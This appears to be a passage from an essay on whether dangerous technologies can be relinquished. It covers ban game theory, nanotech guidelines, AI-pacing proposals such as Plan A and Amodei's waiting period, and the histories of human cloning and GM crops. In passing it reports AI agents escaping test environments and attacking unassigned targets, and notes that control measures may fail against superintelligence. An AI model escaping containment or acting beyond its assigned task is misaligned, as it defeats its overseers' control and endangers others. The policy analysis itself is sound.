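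In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that drawing balls from an urn is a poor model of invention because invention isn't random. New technologies grow out of existing ones through repeated testing and improvement, so researchers could map possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and locate the black balls before anyone draws them. Similarly, a mechanic can repair a car because he knows roughly which parts do what and which ones tend to fail, though the task looks hopeless to someone who knows only that the car has thousands of parts.

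Ćirković is right that foresight makes limited bans more practical. Bostrom partly agrees. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where colour represents how harmful a technology is, and suggests that a ball's texture could hint at its colour. But knowing which technologies are dangerous would not stop anyone from developing them, and might even attract people to them. In Bostrom's imagined history where nuclear weapons are easy to make, Szilard cannot explain the danger without giving away the secret. Lack of foresight is also not the main difficulty with AI and nanotechnology, since Joy named both as dangers in 2000 and companies kept working on them.

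### How the number of actors changes the odds

The chance that a ban holds depends heavily on the number of actors. Suppose each of *N* actors has a 5% chance of building the technology within ten years despite a ban. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them builds it is 0.95^*N*.

| Actors able to build | Chance that nobody builds | Chance that somebody builds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 14% |
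| 20 | 36% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

Each actor is equally trustworthy in every row, but a ban is almost certain to fail within the decade with 100 actors and will probably hold with three. The risk also accumulates over time. If three actors face the same odds in each of five decades, the chance that none of them builds the technology falls to 0.95^15, or 46%. The number of actors would probably also grow over that time as equipment became cheaper. Lasting relinquishment therefore requires keeping the number of capable actors small, and for AI, people can check that number.

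The calculation also assumes that the actors decide independently, which is doubtful for governments because they read the same research, watch one another and respond to the same crises. If all the actors always made the same choice, the chance that nobody builds would be 95% whether there were three or 100. A treaty with good inspections would make governments' choices more alike, because each government's restraint would depend on seeing the others' restraint. But the same dependence means that if one government starts building, many may follow.

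Someone might also abandon relinquishment for unselfish reasons. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is. Each estimates the value of a project that any one of them can carry out alone. If the project is harmful and each of the *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The most optimistic actor therefore determines whether the project happens, and in a large group that actor usually overestimates its value.

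In one of their examples, the true value of the project is −1 and the actors' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile and going ahead. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. In a real case, the landowner Thomas Austin released some European rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done before him but had not. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

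The curse can also prevent a good ban. If a treaty takes effect only when every country ratifies it, a single government that wrongly believes the treaty is harmful can block it for all the others. Even if the ban does take effect, a single mistaken laboratory can later break it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors in this position should become less willing to act alone. They might talk to the others first, or ask what the others' decision not to act implies about their own judgement. This advice is useful for a scientist who wants to do good, but it would have less effect on a company that expects to make a fortune or a government that fears its rival.

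### When building harms the builder

People who think states would never stop usually point to fear of a rival. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to build a powerful technology. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

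If B refrains, A gets 5 by building and 4 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and nothing by refraining. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true of B. Both therefore build and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides building is its only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone.

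Now suppose that the technology might also ruin whoever builds it, so that building alone is worth 3 instead of 5.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A now does better by refraining too. Mutual restraint has become an equilibrium, and no outside power is needed to enforce it. But mutual building is still an equilibrium, because a state that expects its rival to build would rather get 2 than nothing. This is called an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but can each catch a hare alone. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) explains that acting alone is less risky in such a game, although cooperation can yield more. With the payoffs above, A should refrain only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to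 refrain.

The risk does not have to be large to change the game. If ruin is worth −20, an 8% chance of it reduces the value of building alone from 5 to 3, because 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 20 = 3. A catastrophe would probably hit the other state too, and could also happen if both states built. If the same 8% risk applies to those outcomes, the payoff of 2 falls to about 0.2 and the payoff of 0 falls to −1.6. The order of the four payoffs stays the same, so it is still an assurance game.

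*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence has this form, so racing is not inevitable and the task is to give each state enough confidence in the other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a more detailed model, in which two states either pause or race and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mainly on how bad the states think losing control of a superintelligence would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. If they think it bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they think it somewhat less bad, they may be in an assurance game, and if less bad still, both race. In another case, the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the state behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing.

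In this model a pause is hardest to achieve when the two states are nearly level, because a small sacrifice of safety might then decide the race. It is easier when the loser would still share in the benefits, or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing as people become more worried. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which show what researchers and voters fear, but governments may weigh the decision differently.

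A risk to the builder does not always make restraint stable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game of many rounds in which developers choose between safe and unsafe work. If nothing goes wrong, two unsafe developers expect a total of 68 each, and two safe ones expect 59. Unsafe work therefore gives both a higher expected total unless its risk of ruin exceeds 9/68, or about 13%. Above that level, both would do better working safely, but unsafe work is still more tempting in every round. The risk turns a game in which private and common interests agree into something like a prisoner's dilemma, and only a further change would make it an assurance game.

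The outcome of all these games depends on what the players believe. A government that thinks the risk is negligible will believe the first of the two tables above applies, and will build. Its rival may be sure that the second table is correct, but will still build because it expects the first government to. Arguments about the size of the danger therefore also affect whether a ban can work, because a ban becomes easier to keep as more governments come to fear the technology itself. With many states, each has to trust all the others. If each of 20 states were 95% likely to refrain and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would refrain is only 36%.

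### What a leaky ban can still do

The four premises do show that some bans would be broken. If a technology is cheap, easy to hide and very profitable, and thousands of people can build it, somebody will. Sandberg found no historical ban that was completely effective, and he expects somebody to develop deadly "lightweight" technologies sooner or later, even if they are illegal. In his examples, bans worked better when the technology needed large, visible infrastructure, few people wanted it, or one authority could make and enforce the decision.

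A ban that eventually fails can still give people more time to prepare. Suppose enforcement cuts each actor's chance of building the technology over ten years from 5% to 1%. With 20 independent actors, the chance that nobody builds it in that time rises from 36% to 82%. At that rate the ban would still probably fail within a century, but much later than without enforcement. Similarly, if the chance that somebody succeeds in a given year falls from 10% to 2%, the average wait rises from 10 years to 50. Critics are often right that a ban cannot last forever, but supporters who mainly want more time can agree with them and still favor a ban.

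Breaches also differ in how dangerous they are. A secret laboratory that gets halfway to a working assembler has broken the ban without endangering anybody. The premise that one breach may be enough applies to a finished technology that can spread or act by itself, such as a replicating nanobot or an engineered virus. Before that point, secret builders will usually work more slowly than open ones, because they cannot easily recruit, publish or buy equipment.

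More had a better reason for thinking that a ban some people evade is worse than no ban. He argued that responsible people would obey it and others would not, so it would disarm the responsible and leave power with "those full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and concentrate on defences. The comparison with disarmament fits technologies that do what their owners want. For example, democracies that had given up nanotechnology would be in serious danger from a dictator with nanotechnological weapons.

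The comparison fails if the danger is that nobody can control the technology. A superintelligence that escaped from a well-meaning laboratory would be as deadly as one that escaped from a criminal gang, and the laboratory, with more money and better engineers, would probably build it sooner. More's objection is therefore strong against giving up AI systems that people can control and use for defence, but weak against giving up those they cannot control. Before joining a ban that others would partly evade, a government would need to know which kind it was giving up, and developers currently disagree about that.

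## Positions between a permanent ban and no restraint

Many writers reject both a permanent ban and unrestrained development. Some would give up only the most dangerous lines of work within a field. Others would try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, or would delay a dangerous technology until people know how to handle it.

### Fine-grained relinquishment

Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed that self-copying machines could be deadly and often defended Joy against critics who thought such machines impossible. But in *Promise and Peril* (2000), he rejected Joy's remedy. He said they disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how much technology people should give up. People could give up all technology, as the Unabomber wanted, a whole field such as nanotechnology, or only particular things within a field. Kurzweil supported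 only the last, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He thought Joy wanted to abandon whole fields, but Joy's essay does not quite propose that, so the two were closer than their exchange suggests.

Kurzweil thought nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole, because it was the result of a long trend towards making everything smaller and many groups were pursuing it for different reasons. A government that wanted to stop it would have to interfere with makers of computer chips, drugs and materials. He also expected a broad ban to drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

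His main example of fine-grained relinquishment was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded. The institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* states that nanotechnologists agree to forgo "physical entities that can self-replicate in a natural environment". They could still build a machine that copies itself inside a factory from chemicals that only the factory supplies, but not one that copies itself from whatever it finds outdoors.

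The institute's full guidelines, which grew out of a 1999 workshop, turn this into design rules. A device should need a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature, so that an escaped copy would run out of it. It should stop working after a set date. Designers should encrypt its instructions so that any copying error scrambles them. Bacteria evolve because some copying errors still produce a working bacterium, and the encryption is meant to ensure that a faulty copy of a machine never works.

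The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle proposed another safeguard, the "broadcast architecture". Self-replicating machines would receive the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server instead of storing them internally. If the operators switched off the signal, copying would stop everywhere. Kurzweil pointed out that this is impossible in ordinary biology, where every cell contains its own DNA, and he thought nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in that respect.

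These rules protect much better against accidents than against malice. Someone who wanted a destructive replicator would put the instructions back in, and someone who took over the server might control every machine it sent instructions to. Kurzweil therefore also wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He took some comfort from computer viruses, because he estimated that the harm they do is less than a thousandth of the benefit of computer networks. But people usually write the defence against a new computer virus after it has infected some computers, and a similar delay is much less tolerable if the first outbreak can kill millions of people.

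Kurzweil agreed with Joy that some things should never be built, but he also accepted the view of Joy's critics that nobody can stop a whole field. The Foresight rule has no end date, and nanotechnologists would follow it themselves, with regulators to back them up. Within its narrow scope, the rule is full relinquishment. But nobody has built a molecular assembler, so complying has not yet required anyone to give anything up.

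### Drawing a line through AI research

Hughes's objection that AI research has no clear line between safe and dangerous work is troublesome for fine-grained relinquishment because AI has no distinct part that an inspector could check. An inspector could, at least in principle, open a nanomachine and see whether it contains its own instructions. But an AI system that can find flaws in its owner's software can also find them in other people's, and it learns both in the same training.

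The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has tried to specify which AI systems should not be built. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system may have only one or two of these properties. A program that predicts protein shapes can be far better than any person at that task and useless at everything else, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. Aguirre would allow such systems, which he calls "Tool AI", but not any that combine all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people.

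He proposes four measures:

- Developers would have to measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI systems.
- Governments would set hard caps on that computation, partly through security features built into AI chips.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they were not careless. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from it.
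- The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety before anyone developed them, and weaker or narrower ones would face lighter rules.

National governments could begin alone, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, but lasting control would need international agreements. Aguirre sets no end date. He thinks people may eventually choose to build more powerful systems, once they have the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely, and that humanity as a whole should decide. This makes his proposal a moratorium on AGI, although he presents it as a decision about what kind of AI to have.

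Aguirre partly answers Hughes by drawing the line around systems rather than research topics. Nobody can tell from a project's title whether it will lead to something dangerous, but inspectors can count chips and test what a system does. The line is still blurred, because all three properties come in degrees and somebody has to decide how much is "high". Regulators can measure computation, but it is only a rough guide to ability, and they would have to keep lowering the cap as researchers found ways to do more with less. Users could also add a missing property after a system was on sale, for instance by writing a simple program that keeps a general-purpose chatbot working for days without supervision.

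The industry has also moved closer to Aguirre's limit since he proposed it. In March 2025 he wrote that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, but the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments in July 2026 had a good deal of autonomy. In 2025 his rule would mostly have limited future products, but now it might require companies to withdraw or restrict some existing ones.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

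Bostrom doubted that bans could work, and in the same 2002 paper he proposed an alternative called differential technological development. He argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Nielsen (2024) quotes the passage in full in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. In nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many countries had offensive weapons. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

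People can reduce the risk from a dangerous technology without banning it permanently by shortening the gap between its arrival and the arrival of a defence against it. Suppose the technology arrives in 2040, the defence arrives in 2050, and the chance of catastrophe in each unprotected year is 3%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the gap is then 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. If people delay the technology by five years, the chance falls to about 14%. If they also bring the defence forward by five years, the gap disappears.

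Sandberg finds a very early example in ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of how to defend besieged cities, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical. Sandberg divides protective technologies into three kinds.

**Safety technologies** change the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming the weapon. The weapon is as destructive as before, but a thief or a rogue officer can do less with it. Safety measures that come late can meet resistance. The armed forces already had the weapons and resented the locks, and Sandberg cites a claim that for years the codes may have been all zeros.

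**Defensive technologies** protect people from a dangerous technology without changing the technology itself. A large quantum computer would break nearly all the encryption in use when Sandberg wrote, and mathematicians have been designing replacements that should withstand it. He considers this one of the clearest cases of differential development, since everyone could see the danger well before the machine existed. To be fully effective, the replacements have to arrive some years before the computer does, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer is available.

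**Substitute technologies** provide the same benefit with less danger, as solar panels do when they replace coal. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by about 89% (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). Early subsidies therefore lowered the price of later panels by increasing shipments, until solar power could compete with fossil fuels.

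Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies to slowing down dangerous ones, because researchers fight funding cuts but welcome new grants. The unilateralist's curse also becomes an advantage when a project is good, since one willing funder is enough. If five funders each have a 30% chance of recognising that a vaccine is worth developing, the chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, whereas a ban needs everyone to agree. Under Sandberg's approach governments and funders stop nothing, which concedes a great deal to people who oppose restraint. Bostrom concedes more to Joy by including deliberate delay. Nielsen thinks even Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, and compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having although a determined burglar can get past them.

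### The difficulty of knowing the right order

The strategy requires people to know which technologies will be protective before those technologies exist. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it, customers rely on it, and changing course is slow and expensive.

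Experts have missed the importance of new work even when they had good reason to look carefully. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radio waves. Military censors saw no value in his results and let him publish them. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar.

Nielsen objects instead that well-informed people disagree about whether a technology is protective even when they understand it, and he gives five examples. This objection is more serious for anyone who has to decide what to fund.

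| Technology | Why it might reduce danger | Why it might increase danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and strike back | They deter anyone from attacking first | They can devastate another country |
| Missile shield | It stops incoming missiles | Its owner has less to fear from retaliation and might strike first |
| Brain-computer interfaces | They might help people keep up with advanced AI | Companies or governments might use them to influence people |
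| Vaccines | They prevent disease | An attacker could vaccinate its own side and then spread the disease |
| Geoengineering, or deliberate changes to the climate | It might limit global warming | It might disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it |

Superintelligence also belongs on this list. In 2002 Bostrom recommended developing it early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first nanotechnological weapons and the defences against them. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people would now consider work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether opinions changed mainly because public worry shifted from nanotechnology to AI after 2002.

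Differential development can still work in some cases despite this objection. Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvements come in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Foresight is much harder for general-purpose technologies, which have many effects, both good and bad. Differential development is therefore good guidance for vaccines and encryption, but it is less helpful for AI, beyond the advice to work out how to make AI safe before making it powerful.

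### Putting off superintelligence to 2040

Several recent proposals would give safety research that head start by slowing AI down. The most detailed is *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* presents a scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under its recommended course, called Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it.

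The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

1. In the late 2020s the two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move nearly all existing ones to data centres that both can inspect.
2. From the early 2030s companies train stronger systems under a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise at the same rate.
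3. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the most brilliant people. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and put them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want.
4. When people are very certain that the systems are trustworthy, perhaps around 2040, they give them the final say over a few matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Only then does anyone build superintelligence.

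Plan A stops the most advanced work for about a decade, while ordinary use of AI continues. It concedes to the sceptics that nobody can prevent superintelligence forever and, according to Axios' *First look*, holds that people can only slow it down until the world is ready. It also shares the optimists' hopes for growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and Plan A expects the permitted systems to cure diseases and multiply incomes.

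Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than a decade or two. The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but an 8% chance of lasting fifty. Each government might also hide about 1.5% of its chips, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a secret programme of that size would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and methods would improve until almost anyone could train a dangerous system. The world would also remain exposed while it waited to nuclear war, engineered plagues and other dangers that a trustworthy AI might prevent.

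These are good reasons for not relying on a very long delay, but they don't show that ten years would be enough. The plan relies on AI systems to solve alignment before anyone is sure those systems are aligned. Alexander answers that guards, monitoring and isolation can control a system with human-level ability even if it is untrustworthy, though they would fail against a superintelligence. If the controls worked but the research took 40 years, the governments would have to choose between prolonging a fragile agreement and going ahead unprepared.

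A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted a stricter plan than Plan A. If researchers were free to share ideas, the commenter argued, they might find a method efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the spread of such knowledge, as they have done with radar and nuclear weapons. Another reader replied that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow research on algorithms. The project argued that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. The scenario also outlines a longer halt called Plan S, which the project takes seriously and thinks might be better than Plan A.

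Timing has since become a bigger problem. Alexander estimated that the technology for monitoring the data centres was one to two years away. In the title of an update published on 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would probably happen in 2027 after all. If that is right, governments would have to agree to stop before the monitoring was ready. Eight days after the update, the project published a separate proposal to slow AI by reallocating computing power.

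### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it soon afterwards. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

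The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, describes this as a request to prepare for coordination, without any change of pace now. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. That wording helped people with very different views to sign, because someone who wants a halt next month and someone who wants one only in an emergency can both agree that the world should be able to stop.

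The signatories turned to a government because no company or country wants to slow down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports. The letter is useful evidence that many insiders would like everyone to slow down together if that became possible, but weaker evidence that their companies would accept losing business to do so, because a company loses no customers when insiders sign a letter.

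### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the July incident at OpenAI, agents had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous AI from them. But he thought even an extra year or two of safety research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

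Amodei's position is a reply to the Collingridge dilemma. He is betting that there is a period when AI is advanced enough to study and people can still change its course, and that this period is now. But he runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in believing that earlier restraint would have been pointless. People could also have used the time since 2023 to build the institutions he now says are missing.

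In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants Congress to pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

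A fixed wait slows progress most when progress is fastest. If a company needs six months to develop each generation of models, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to about nine months, so progress is a third slower. If AI shortened the work to one month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to four months, and progress would be three-quarters slower. These slowdowns are upper limits, since the company could continue some of the work with older models during the wait. The rule would therefore restrain an intelligence explosion much more than ordinary research. But it gains little time per generation. Even one extra year would take about four waits of 90 days or six of 60, and Plan A aims for ten years.

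Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. The suspicion has some basis. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei also wants to keep limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors.

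Other parts of the plan don't fit the accusation well. A company that wanted protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits if it followed the rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei opposes weakening liability and says states should be free to go further in most areas. The waiting period would also apply to whichever company had the strongest model. Even a rule that benefits the company that proposed it can be good for the public.

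Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but criticises it from the opposite direction to Sacks. Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the example they set does not justify speeding up the field. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely, but Anthropic itself would decide whether that was the case.

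## Stopping development and stopping wide use: human cloning and GM foods

People who think the world can give up a technology usually point to human cloning and GM foods. No human cloning has been confirmed, and European farmers grow almost no GM crops. Sceptics reply that in both cases only use was restrained, because scientists kept improving the methods in laboratories and, for GM crops, in other countries' fields. If the sceptics are right, neither case is good evidence that governments could stop the development of AI.

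### Human cloning

Scientists clone an animal from a body cell by nuclear transfer. They replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a cell from the animal to be copied. If the egg develops into an embryo, they transfer it to a surrogate mother. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh did this with udder cells from an adult sheep. They made 277 reconstructed eggs, of which 29 became embryos fit to transfer. One of those became Dolly, born on 5 July 1996.

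Governments began to react within weeks of the announcement in February 1997. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning in March. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty protocol that forbids creating a person genetically identical to another, living or dead. Japan passed a law in 2000 with prison terms of up to ten years, and Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The United States never passed a federal ban. The House of Representatives voted for one in 2001 and 2003, but senators could not agree on whether to also forbid cloning embryos for research.

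The same disagreement prevented a worldwide treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed that the United Nations ban reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a child, which hardly any government wanted to defend. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning research cloning too, and Britain, Belgium and China refused. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, but it is not binding, so there are many national bans but no global one.

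Research on cloned human embryos continued in countries that allowed it. Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University announced in 2004 and 2005 that his team had obtained stem cells from such embryos, but the journal *Science* retracted both papers after investigators found that the data were fabricated. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned embryos in 2013, and with the best eggs it needed as few as two to produce a line of cells. Other teams did the same in 2014 with cells from adults. These embryos were only a few days old, but anyone trying to clone a baby would start by making embryos in the same way.

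Scientists also learned to clone more kinds of animal, including primates.

| Published | Animal | Embryos transferred | Clones that survived infancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Sheep (Dolly) | 29 | 1 |
| 2005 | Dog | 1,095 | 1 |
| 2018 | Long-tailed macaque, from fetal cells | 79 | 2 |
| 2018 | Long-tailed macaque, from adult cells | 181 | 0 |
| 2024 | Rhesus macaque, from fetal cells | 11 | 1 |

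The rates are not strictly comparable, because the teams transferred embryos at different ages and some selected them more carefully. The rhesus team, for instance, began with 113 embryos. It also replaced the cells that would have formed the placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo, because faulty placentas had probably killed many earlier clones.

Animal cloning is now a business. A Texas company, ViaGen, has charged about $50,000 to clone a dog, and Argentine breeders clone polo ponies. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that meat and milk from cloned cattle, pigs and goats were as safe as any other.

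The bans therefore stop one step, the transfer of a cloned human embryo to a womb. Sandberg thinks they have succeeded simply because so few people want a cloned child. This is plausible, since most infertile couples have other ways to have a child related to at least one of them. But a few people did want to try. In 2001 the Italian doctor Severino Antinori announced plans to clone babies, and in December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, claimed that a cloned baby had been born but never produced evidence.

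The danger of human cloning probably did as much to prevent it as the lack of demand. Anyone who wanted a copy of themselves would need to use adult cells. When the Shanghai team behind the cloned macaques of 2018 tried that, 42 surrogates had 22 pregnancies, and the only two infants born alive soon died. No respectable clinic would offer a woman those odds, even if it were legal. Danger is a weaker barrier than a lack of demand, because it shrinks whenever someone makes cloning safer in monkeys.

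### GM foods in Europe

Farmers took up GM crops quickly. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports that the area planted worldwide rose from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999. Over the same three years, the share of people opposed to GM food grew from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Campaigners concentrated on shops. When Iceland Foods, a British supermarket chain, dropped GM ingredients from its own-brand products, nearly every large food retailer in Europe followed.

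Governments then stopped approving new GM crops. Most writers date this from 1998 or 1999 and call it a de facto moratorium, because no law established it and it held only because enough national governments refused to vote for approvals. The moratorium formally ended in 2004, but Mohorčich considers it still in force in practice. Since then, the EU has approved only one more GM crop for planting, Amflora, a potato that the German company BASF designed to produce industrial starch. BASF soon withdrew it, and a European court annulled the approval in 2013.

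The United States, Canada and Argentina, whose farmers were losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports, took the EU to the World Trade Organization. In a report that Safrin's *Anticipating the Storm* dates to 29 September 2006, the panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that six member states had banned particular products without properly assessing the risks. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it could not force anyone to plant or eat it.

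In 2015 the EU made refusal easier with a directive that lets a member state forbid the planting of an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as land-use planning or farm policy. The only such crop left was MON810, a maize that produces its own insecticide. It was illegal in all or part of nineteen EU countries, according to a US Department of Agriculture report quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021). Farmers in Spain and Portugal grew about 102,000 hectares of it, 1% of the EU's maize. Spain has about 95% of the EU's GM crop area, according to Guerrero's *Spain* (2025).

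Europe's restraint is narrower than these figures suggest. Its livestock farmers depend on imported GM feed, so Europeans who would not buy GM food still regularly eat meat from animals raised on GM soya. Some African governments also distinguished between using GM crops and growing them during the famine of 2002. Safrin reports that Zimbabwe, Lesotho, Mozambique and Malawi eventually accepted donated GM grain after it had been milled into flour, which could not be planted. Zambia refused the grain altogether, although 2.9 million people there were at risk of starvation.

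The rules have begun to loosen because the technology changed. Older genetic engineering usually inserted a gene from another species at a largely random place. The CRISPR method, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, can make a small change at a chosen place, sometimes one that ordinary breeding could have produced. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2018 that the GM laws also covered gene-edited plants. The EU adopted new rules for these plants on 17 June 2026, but the old laws apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

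The new regulation will exempt edited plants from the GM laws once officials have verified that they are equivalent to conventionally bred plants (European Commission, *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, 2026). Other edited plants stay under the GM rules, with some adaptations. Farm animals and microorganisms still have no such route to approval (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026).

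### What Europe's refusal did elsewhere

GM crops kept spreading in almost all the other places that had adopted them. Farmers planted a record 216 million hectares in 2025, about 127 times as much as in 1996, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026). Brazil alone had 70 million hectares, and China's area grew by 79% in a single year. The EU had roughly 100,000 hectares, about 0.05% of the total. These figures are estimates, and counts vary by source. For 2024, the consultancy AgbioInvestor counted 209.8 million hectares worldwide, while the count from the industry-backed organisation ISAAA, quoted in Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*, was about 4% higher.

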